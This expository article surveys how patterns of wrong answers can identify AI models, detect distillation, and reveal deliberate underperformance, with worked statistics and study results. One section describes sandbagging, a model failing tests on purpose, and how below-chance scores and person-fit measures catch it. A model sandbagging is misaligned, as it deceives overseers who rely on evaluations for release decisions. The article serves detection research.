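# Error Profiles as Fingerprints of AI Models: Identity, Distillation and Faked Weakness

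## What an error profile is and what it might reveal

An AI model's error profile is the record of which questions it gets wrong on a test and which wrong answers it gives. Developers and public leaderboards usually report only the share of right answers, so two models with the same share look equal even if they failed different questions. Researchers have begun to treat the pattern of failures as a fingerprint, meaning any measurable regularity in a model's outputs that separates it from other models. Teachers have long reasoned in a similar way, suspecting copying when two exam papers contain the same odd mistakes.

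Most of the work concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Three practical worries motivate it. Companies sell access to models, but customers cannot easily check that they are getting the model named. Developers can cheaply train a new model on a rival model's output. Decisions about releasing a model depend partly on tests that the model might fail on purpose.

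### A ten-question example

Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, answer the same ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options. In testing, a question or task is called an item, and a wrong option is called a distractor. Bold letters mark the wrong answers.

| Item | Right option | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | **A** |
| 3 | A | **C** | **C** | A |
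| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | B | B | B | **D** |
| 6 | D | **B** | **B** | D |
| 7 | A | A | A | A |
| 8 | C | C | C | **B** |
| 9 | A | **D** | **D** | A |
| 10 | D | D | D | D |
| Score | | 7 | 7 | 7 |

X, Y and Z have the same score, but Z missed items 2, 5 and 8, while X and Y both missed 3, 6 and 9. X and Y also chose the same distractor on each item they missed. If Y had answered B, A and C instead, it would still have failed the same items as X, but they would have no wrong answers in common, and the case for a link between them would be much weaker.

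Two systems can reach the same accuracy by different methods, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared image-recognition systems with people by checking whether their errors fell on the same images. Their measure, error consistency, is how far two systems are right and wrong on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The correction matters because accurate systems often agree anyway. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on about 81% of items by chance. However, error consistency ignores which wrong answer each system gives. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are always wrong count as perfectly consistent even if their wrong answers differ, and they built a measure that treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

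Real models with similar scores can also have different error profiles. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items on matters such as refusing harmful requests. They compared 134 of the models in all 8,911 possible pairs. In 41 pairs, the two models were so close in estimated ability that a 40-item test could not separate them on any benchmark, yet they differed on a median of 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items.

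How suspicious the match between X and Y is depends on the items. If all ten were equally hard and every distractor equally tempting, two unrelated models with seven right answers each would match this closely about once in 3,240 tries. Real items vary in both respects. On the test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got an item wrong chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. With distractors that tempting, three matching wrong answers would be unremarkable.

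### The same model, asked twice

An error profile is of little use unless the model reproduces it. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies. A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, but its replies can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds up numbers. This changes the rounding, which occasionally changes which token is most probable.

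An error profile can change a lot between runs even when the score hardly moves. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of how models use a scientific simulator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same 200 multiple-choice items four times under one protocol. It flipped between right and wrong at least once on 59% of the items, but gains on some items cancelled losses on others, so its score had a standard deviation of only 4.1 percentage points. Results were steadier on the particle-physics tasks in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), where ten models were run five times and 82.5% of the model–task combinations kept the same result. No general figure exists for how stable a profile is, so an investigator has to measure stability on the test being used.

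A model's wrong answers to individual questions can be very stable. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages that contained the answers, and put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Nine questions are a small sample, and the model had little information without the passages, but the result shows that a model's guesses can be far from random.

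A usable profile therefore records how often a model gives each answer over repeated runs. The investigator also needs to know how much a model disagrees with itself before interpreting a disagreement between two models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a median self-disagreement of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where the automatic scoring was more sensitive to small changes in wording. Settings also affect a model's answers. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 41 models and found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed the replies slightly more, on average, than switching to another model of the same family.

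### Identity, descent and hidden ability

Investigators hope to draw three inferences from an error profile, and each needs its own comparison.

Identity is the claim that the same system is answering. Testing it requires a stored profile from a reference model, which is a model of known identity or history that an investigator compares with a suspect one. The investigator usually has only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read replies but can't see the model's internal activity or its weights, the numbers set by training. An error profile suits this situation because it consists only of replies. For the same reason, a match shows only that the behaviour has continued, since models with different weights could in principle behave alike on the chosen items.

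In closed-set identification, the true model is certain to be in the investigator's collection, so the method only has to pick the nearest reference. In open-set identification, the true model may be missing, so the method must be able to return a verdict of "unknown", which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, define as too little support for any registered model. A customer checking a commercial service is normally in the open-set position, since the provider could be running a model nobody has profiled. Catching more unknown models can mean identifying fewer known ones correctly. In one test with 20 known models, the identification method in *CAPTA* (2026), which targets the models behind AI agents, caught 79.7% of unknown models and correctly named 98.6% of known ones when its threshold was set to reject 1% of known models by mistake. With the threshold set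 to reject 10%, it caught 94.5% of unknown models and correctly named 89.8% of known ones.

Descent means that one system learned from another. This usually happens through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a common form, in which the developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the replies, and trains the student to reproduce them. If the replies contain mistakes, the student may learn those as well.

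A striking overlap is not enough to establish this. On one public leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and a model called Palmyra from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the items that both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. The figure would fit one model under two names, a lightly altered copy, or a student and its teacher. It would not reveal which came first either, because overlap is symmetrical. An investigator therefore needs a candidate teacher and, beside it, an unrelated control: a model of similar ability with no link to the suspect. If the suspect shares as many mistakes with the control as with the candidate, the items probably explain the likeness. Rawat and colleagues add an earlier version of the suspect model as a baseline, which helps to separate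 a likeness that arrived with later training from one that was there before. (They call their method black-box, though it requires the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which is more than the text of a reply.)

The claim of hidden ability is that the model fails on purpose. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's real ability, or hiding an ability during a test. Definitions differ in how much motive they require. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, defines it as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability, while *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reserves the term for a tendency to under-represent abilities strategically, where that may be in the model's interests. This difference affects how to interpret experiments. When a researcher tells a model to fail and it does, the experiment shows that the model can hide an ability, but not whether it would do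 so unprompted.

Evaluators can look for faked weakness by comparing a model's errors with those expected from honest failure. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter right by guessing. Blind guessing would get all 40 out of 40 such questions wrong only about once in 100,000 tries, so a model with that result has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. Cacioli takes this reasoning from clinical tests for feigned impairment, but warns that other causes, such as quirks in how a language model handles the list of options, can also push its score below chance.

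A model that deliberately limits its score to 7 out of 10 leaves no such trace. The investigator must then check whether it failed the items that a model of its apparent ability ought to fail. Person-fit measures this by estimating how plausible a set of right and wrong answers is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. Any test of this kind will wrongly flag some honest models, and the share it flags is its false-positive rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set theirs at 10%, which would flag about 17 of the 171 ordinary models in their comparison group.

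### Style, preference and planted signals

The error profile is one of several kinds of fingerprint, and some of the others currently identify models very well. One of these is style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify which of five chat models wrote a reply. It was correct for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each reply reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses.

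Preferences can also distinguish models. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers to requests with no right answer, such as "Name a sound". Forty such answers identified the exact model from a closed set of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% by chance.

Both kinds of fingerprint, like the error profile, arise without anyone intending them. A developer can also plant a signal on purpose, such as by training a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, or by skewing its word choice in a pattern that only the developer can detect. Wang and colleagues call the planted signal a watermark and reserve "fingerprint" for behaviour that already exists, but the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "fingerprinting" for both and separates intrinsic from invasive methods. Planting a signal requires advance cooperation from whoever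 controls the model, whereas an outsider can record an error profile at any time.

An error profile differs from style and preference because each test item has a right answer. The profile therefore carries information about ability, so it can provide evidence about sandbagging in a way that a model's favourite word cannot. But having right answers also makes identification harder, because they look the same whichever model gives them. A model that gets every item right has no error profile, so the test has to be hard enough for the models being tested.

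### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these inferences comes from four kinds of work. One is statistical theory, which can establish how much overlap would occur by chance, given stated assumptions about the models and the items.

A survey of public models can show how common a given similarity is, but seldom what caused it. In the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues analysed, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. A pair's agreement therefore has to be clearly above that 60% baseline to be suspicious.

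A controlled experiment can establish cause because the researchers set each model's training history. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models on the outputs of three known teachers and checked whether their method correctly identified each student's teacher. Each student had only one teacher, in the last stage of training, but commercial models may have had several at different stages.

Field studies can show that something happens in services people actually use, but the researcher rarely knows the true answer and needs a second line of evidence. Parikh tested 96 endpoints (points of access to a model) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. One was advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. The identification became convincing when its replies also identified it as Gemma 4 and it billed for the number of tokens Gemma 4 would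 have counted.

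## Telling shared mistakes from coincidence

To judge whether two models share more mistakes than they would by coincidence, an investigator has to estimate how often unrelated models agree. Methods differ mainly in what they count as agreement and what they assume about unrelated models.

### Agreement on right and wrong

To calculate error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compare two figures. The observed agreement is the share of items on which the two models are both right or both wrong. The expected agreement comes from their accuracies, p₁ and p₂. If their errors are independent, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so:

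expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail exactly the same items. It is negative if they agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 items, each gets 200 wrong, and 120 of those errors fall on the same items.

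| | Observed items | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 640 |
| Only the first right | 80 | 160 |
| Only the second right | 80 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 40 |

The observed agreement is 0.84 and the expected agreement is 0.68, so the error consistency is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as a share of copied results. If the second model copies the first model's result on a random share of the items and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy, the error consistency equals the share copied. In the example, copying 500 results would produce 100 shared errors, and independent answers to the other 500 items would add about 20, for a total of about 120.

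However, the same 120 shared errors can arise without copying. Suppose a third of the items are hard, each model independently fails 60% of those, and both get the rest right. Each model still gets 200 items wrong, 120 of them shared, and the error consistency is again 0.5. The index can't distinguish copying from shared difficulty because its estimate of chance treats all items as equally difficult.

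Unequal accuracy causes a different problem, because it limits how high error consistency can be. If one model is 90% accurate and another is 60% accurate, they must differ in correctness on at least 30% of items, so their error consistency can't exceed about 0.29. A weak student could therefore inherit all its teacher's mistakes and still have low error consistency with it. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing a test on which the reference model gets half the items right, because error consistency then equals the share of answers copied from the reference, whatever the other model's accuracy.

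The index is also noisy. With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.57, but with 100 items it would run from about 0.29 to 0.71. Klein and colleagues estimate such intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the index many times. When they applied this to a well-known ranking of 52 image-recognition models by similarity to people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbour's.

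### Agreement on the same wrong answer

The investigator can learn more from the 120 shared errors by checking which distractors the models chose. If the three distractors on each four-option item are equally attractive, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same one a third of the time, which gives about 40 matches. If one distractor on each item instead draws 70% of wrong answers and the other two draw 15% each, the chance of a match rises to 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535, which gives about 64 matches.

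Accounting for uneven distractors can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the two models chose the same distractor on 70 of the 120 items. The chance of unrelated models matching that often would be less than one in ten million if the distractors were equally attractive, but about one in six with the uneven distractors.

The measure that Goel and colleagues built, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), also takes account of how confident each model is in its answer. For every item, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, then add up the products over all the options. The total is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. In the formula below, p₁(o) is the probability that the first model gives to option o, p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the right option, and k is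 the number of options:

observed agreement = average over items of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average over items of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a service returns only its answers, the investigator can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. On two-option items, this version of CAPA is the same as error consistency.

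Including the probabilities can change the result a lot. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, two models answer two items with two options each. Both choose the first option each time, which is right on one item and wrong on the other, so their error consistency is 1. But one model gives its choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the other gives 0.7 and 0.6, and their CAPA is only 0.21. An unsure model also scores low against an exact copy of itself (the less confident model here would have a CAPA of just 0.09), so the investigator has to measure self-agreement for CAPA too.

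CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely, hence its 1/(k − 1) term. In the 1,000-item example, where the two models chose the same distractor on 70 items, CAPA computed from answers alone is 0.39. Two models that failed the same 120 items but chose independently among the unevenly popular distractors would average 0.38. Almost all of the score could therefore come from hard items and popular distractors.

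### Methods from the exam hall

Exam boards have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1970s, because they need to know when two candidates' papers are too alike. One widely used measure is the omega index, which Wollack, a researcher in educational testing, introduced in 1997. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2018), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, describe a version that treats one candidate as the possible source and the other as the suspect. M is the number of questions on which they gave the same answer, and πᵢ is the probability that an honest suspect would have chosen the source's answer to question i:

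ω = (M − Σπᵢ) / √(Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

The numerator is the number of matches beyond what honest work would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of matches, assuming the questions are independent. A value above about 3.1 should occur by chance for one honest pair in a thousand.

The hard part is estimating πᵢ. The omega index uses a nominal response model, which gives each option a baseline appeal and a slope for how that appeal changes with the candidate's ability. For example, a distractor might attract candidates who half know the subject more than those who know nothing. The estimate therefore reflects both the distractor's popularity and the suspect's ability.

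Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied an extended version of this approach to 189 language models and 31,554 items. On one item whose right answer was "the Sun", it was mainly models with partial knowledge that chose the distractor "Saturn". Across the whole collection, ranking the models by ability from their wrong answers alone gave nearly the same order as using all their answers, with a rank correlation of 0.943. The choice of distractor therefore carries a lot of information, but much of it is about ability, so two unrelated models of similar ability will tend to choose some of the same distractors.

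Romero and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, counting matches is the best possible test. Their proof uses a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing a given number of matches if the suspect copied a particular set of answers, divided by the probability if the suspect copied nothing. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for any fixed false-positive rate, an investigator catches the most copiers by flagging the cases with the highest ratios. They showed that the ratio rises with the number of matches whichever answers the suspect copied, so the investigator can set a cut-off on the number of matches without guessing which answers were copied.

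The proof assumes that the investigator knows the true value of every πᵢ and looks only at the number of matches. An investigator who also considers which answers match can do better, because a rare shared error is much stronger evidence than a common one. Suppose a copier copies a random half of its answers from the source and works out the rest alone. A match on an answer that an honest suspect would give with probability π is then (0.5 + 0.5π)/π times as likely under copying as under honest work.

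| Matching answer | Chance that an honest suspect gives it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to an easy question | 90% | 1.06 |
| Popular distractor | 70% | 1.2 |
| Rare distractor | 5% | 10.5 |

If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply, so one match on the rare distractor counts as much as about twelve matches on the popular one. Each answer that doesn't match halves the ratio. But the result is sensitive to errors in estimating rarity. If honest suspects actually choose the "rare" distractor 20% of the time, the ratio for a match drops from 10.5 to 3. Few test-takers choose a rare distractor, so there is little data for estimating its frequency.

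Romero and colleagues tested the index on Colombia's 2009 national school tests. They formed 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat each exam in different rooms and so couldn't have copied. They set the cut-off to flag one honest pair in 1,000, and their preferred version of omega flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 per 1,000 across twelve exams. They then simulated copying by replacing some of one pupil's answers with the other's. The preferred version caught more of this simulated copying than any other version that kept close to the intended false-positive rate.

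They also compared real exam rooms under three levels of supervision. Most schools supervised their own pupils, regional governments supervised a second group, and the national testing institute supervised a third. In most of the exams, the index flagged the largest share of pairs in the schools that supervised their own pupils. It also flagged far fewer pairs in October, when only a third of pupils took the same subject at once, than in May, when they all did.

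We would expect both patterns if the index detects copying, but they are indirect evidence. The groups don't appear to have been fully random, and the more closely supervised ones also used several versions of each test. Nobody knew which pupils had copied. Even a large anomaly can leave the cause uncertain. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reaches this conclusion about a university class whose average fell from 95.7 on a take-home exam to 48.8 on a supervised one.

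To check the false-positive rate directly, an investigator would need a large set of model pairs that certainly have nothing in common. Such a set is difficult to assemble because many models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and their developers often don't disclose what those collections contain.

### Agreement without copying

Question difficulty is the most obvious innocent cause of agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from two public leaderboards using a baseline that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models the excess became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had earlier sorted questions by difficulty and found that average CAPA was similar for easy and hard ones. Jo and colleagues' test is more demanding because it adjusts expected agreement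 for each question.

Their adjustment can also hide a real link, because they estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has inherited the same mistake, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement largely vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They saw the same effect in a simpler setting, with 57 small models trained to predict people's incomes. The 40 models of one type looked unrelated until the researchers added other types.

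Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline is flexible enough to explain all the agreement without a link between the models. The data alone therefore can't settle whether a link exists, and an investigator has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as innocent. It also makes sense to estimate question difficulty using models from a wide range of developers, not mainly models related to the suspect.

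Shared training data is harder to adjust for. Two models trained on the same web page may repeat its errors even though neither learned from the other. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In three experiments, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. The shared photographs are a plausible reason, but the networks also had similar general designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

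*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found a similar pattern in text models. Across 105 pairs of models, errors on each question had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Pairs from the same family were not clearly more alike than other pairs, so a strong correlation on these questions would be poor evidence of descent. The study lists similar training text, the construction of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main cause.

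Mistakes in the answer key turn right answers into apparent errors. If the key to a multiple-choice question is wrong, every model that knows the subject will choose the same option and be marked wrong. An investigator who gives extra weight to unusual shared errors should first check the key for those questions by hand.

The format of a test can create agreement too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models, then repeated them with the options moved to different letters. With the options in their original order, the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies, so it appeared to be good at questions whose right answer was "A". Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the 24 models' errors followed the answer letters rather than the content of the questions. Much of that pattern came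 from this one model.

To reduce the effect, Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among the letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test. Ali then adjusted for skill and difficulty and measured the remaining agreement between models in all 276 pairs. The two most similar pairs were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which are successive releases of the same models. Ali chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that related models can still be detected after these corrections.

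### Few errors and many pairs

Very accurate models have few errors to compare. If two models each get 99% of 1,000 items right, they make only ten errors each, and one more shared error raises their error consistency by about 0.1. In the earlier example, where each model made 200 errors, one more shared error would raise it by about 0.006. Suppose the two accurate models share five errors and choose the same distractor each time. Unrelated models with five shared errors would match that well once in 243 tries if the distractors were equally attractive, and about once in 23 with the uneven distractors from the earlier example.

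Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at this level. If five of the 1,000 keyed answers are wrong, two models that know the subject could share five "errors" for that reason alone. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items and accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%, so an investigator comparing strong models needs a test that is hard enough as well as long enough.

False matches also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. A collection of 100 models contains 4,950 pairs. If none of the models are related, a test that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in 1,000 will produce about five false matches. An investigator who searches the collection and reports only the most striking match may well be reporting one of these.

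The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match in the collection to one in 1,000, each pair would have to pass a threshold of about one in five million. This makes false matches unlikely, but it can miss many real links. Romero and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false matches among the flagged pairs. It ranks the m comparisons from the smallest p-value to the largest, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no link. It then finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than i/m times the permitted share, and flags the comparisons from rank 1 through rank i.

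The version of the procedure that Romero and colleagues used assumes that comparisons between honest candidates are independent. They warn that poor supervision could break this assumption by encouraging several pupils in a room to copy. Comparisons between models also break it, because each model belongs to many pairs, and a model with an unusual preference for certain answer letters can distort every comparison that includes it.

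Some matches are strong enough to survive any reasonable correction for the number of pairs compared. For example, Text-unicorn and Palmyra, the nearly identical pair that Kim and colleagues found, were both wrong on about 3,000 items. Investigators can retest pairs with weaker matches on new items. Chance matches will mostly disappear, but agreement that comes from shared training text will probably reappear.

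## How often public models make the same mistakes

Several groups have measured how often public models make the same mistakes, mostly because they worry that models working together will fail in the same cases. Their surveys provide data on how often unrelated models share mistakes, which would otherwise have to be assumed, although some pairs that look unrelated may have undisclosed links.

### Agreement on two leaderboards

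Kim and colleagues analysed answers that two leaderboards had collected. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, runs a leaderboard of mainly open models, which anyone can download and modify. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard also includes commercial models from large companies. Kim and colleagues kept 349 of the 2,041 models from Hugging Face. They started with the 500 most accurate and allowed at most five from any individual who had modified other developers' models.

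| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The two averages aren't directly comparable, because models choosing among three wrong options match by chance more often than models choosing among nine. On a scale where random choice is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the averages are 0.34 for Hugging Face and 0.40 for HELM.

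Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. A regression estimates how much each feature of a pair contributes to agreement while holding the others constant. The rates below follow from their coefficients. "High accuracy" means accuracy one standard deviation above the average model's.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 40% | 60% |
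| Average accuracy, same company | 46% | 62% |
| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | 54% | not available |
| High accuracy, nothing in common | 45% | 74% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company and an architecture (the underlying model design) raised agreement more than high accuracy did. The leaderboard contains many modified versions of the same open models, so a shared architecture may well mean a shared ancestor. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than company. Kim and colleagues couldn't include architecture in the HELM analysis because companies often keep it secret.

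These features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Undisclosed links between models could explain much of the rest. The estimates are also less certain than they look, because the regression treats 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent observations even though they come from only 349 models.

### Text-unicorn and Palmyra

One HELM pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, the nearly identical models mentioned earlier, agreed far more often than the regression would predict. Of the roughly 3,000 questions that both models got wrong, they gave different answers on only about four, an agreement rate of 99.87%.

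Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which can also process images, appears to build on the same language model as Llama 3.1 70B. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. If text-unicorn and Palmyra had agreed at that rate, they would have differed on about 90 questions instead of four.

The simplest explanation for so close a match is that the two names pointed to the same model, or nearly the same one, when HELM tested them. Distillation is possible but less likely, since the student would have had to pick the same wrong answer as its teacher on almost every question that both got wrong. A mix-up in the leaderboard's records, with one set of answers stored under two names, would also produce this result. Coincidence and tempting distractors can't plausibly explain it.

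The match is therefore strong evidence that the models or their published data are linked, but not of wrongdoing, because one company can license a model from another without announcing it. New answers from both models would rule out a mix-up in the records, but only the companies' documents could show what agreement, if any, explains the match.

### More capable models, more similar mistakes

The link between accuracy and agreement also appears with a different measure, CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, all officially released by their developers, on two broad sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA, meaning their mistakes were more alike. The pattern also held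 within individual subjects.

Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so that successive versions of one model wouldn't account for the result. But a developer can train on a rival's outputs, so some of the convergence could still come from distillation.

Strong models could also share more wrong answers without any copying. Weak models fail many questions because they know nothing about the subject, and their guesses may scatter across all the wrong options. Strong models may fail mainly on questions where one wrong option is nearly right, which would make unrelated models more likely to choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't adjust for this. CAPA doesn't either.

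Training methods may also contribute. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models further trained to follow instructions. An unusual architecture didn't seem to make a model's mistakes much more distinctive.

Neither survey followed models over time, so the evidence that agreement is rising is indirect. More capable models agree more, and newer models tend to be more capable. Both surveys also predate the current generation of models, which answer many of the same questions correctly, so there are fewer mistakes to compare.

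Convergence also makes it risky to let one model mark another's answers. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same ones. In Goel and colleagues' example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked against a key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An investigator who uses a model as judge may therefore miss the mistakes that the judge and the suspect share.

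### Whether errors reveal a model's family

If a model's errors reflect its origin, models from the same family should have more mistakes in common than models from different families. Two 2026 studies appear to disagree on how much family matters.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 models from eight families on 20,001 questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Bugaud then used a clustering program to sort the models into eight groups from the correlations, without the family names. The groups partly matched the real families, scoring 0.42 on an index where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Errors were still so similar across the whole collection that the 17 models provided about as much information as three independent models.

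In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open language models from five families on true-or-false claims. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. For the family comparison, they fitted two types of probe, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

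| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

So both studies found lower correlations across families. The apparent conflict comes mainly from false agreement, which depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

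false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. If replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, this falls to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, it is 9.8% again, even with the lower correlation.

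Accuracy had a similar effect on the actual comparison. Two of the five families contained only one model, so these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the difference in accuracy between same-family and cross-family pairs almost disappeared, but the benefit of mixing families remained small. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, it was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs.

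Bugaud's correlations would not imply a large benefit either. By the same formula, two models that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on about 14.7% of questions if they come from the same family, and about 12.5% if they come from different families. The conversion is rough because Bugaud's image questions allowed partial credit.

The choice of models probably matters too. Ten of Bugaud's 15 same-family pairs come from one family, Qwen2.5-VL, and three of that family's five members are fine-tuned versions of a model of the same size. Another pair is one model with two different prompts. Near-copies like these are easier to group than more distantly related models. Gorbett and colleagues' sample included models from the same family that differed greatly in size. When they compared only models of similar size, the drop in correlation across families was no longer statistically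 clear.

The tasks and measurements also differ. Image questions can have many wrong answers, but Bugaud's correlations are based only on how correct each answer was. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so neither comparison could use which wrong answer a model chose. Using probes also requires access to a model's internals. Gorbett and colleagues fitted both probes in a pair on the same examples, which can itself make their errors more alike. Fitting the logistic probes on separate examples lowered the correlation by 0.04.

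Larger collections of models give mixed evidence on how clearly model families show up in shared errors. After adjusting for question difficulty, Jo and colleagues found that the Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which matched the models' makers and families more closely than their accuracy or best subjects. The HELM models showed no such clusters.

Family membership is a poor predictor of how often a particular pair of models makes the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found false-agreement rates from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, while the difference between family groups was only about one percentage point.

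### Forecasts and invented facts

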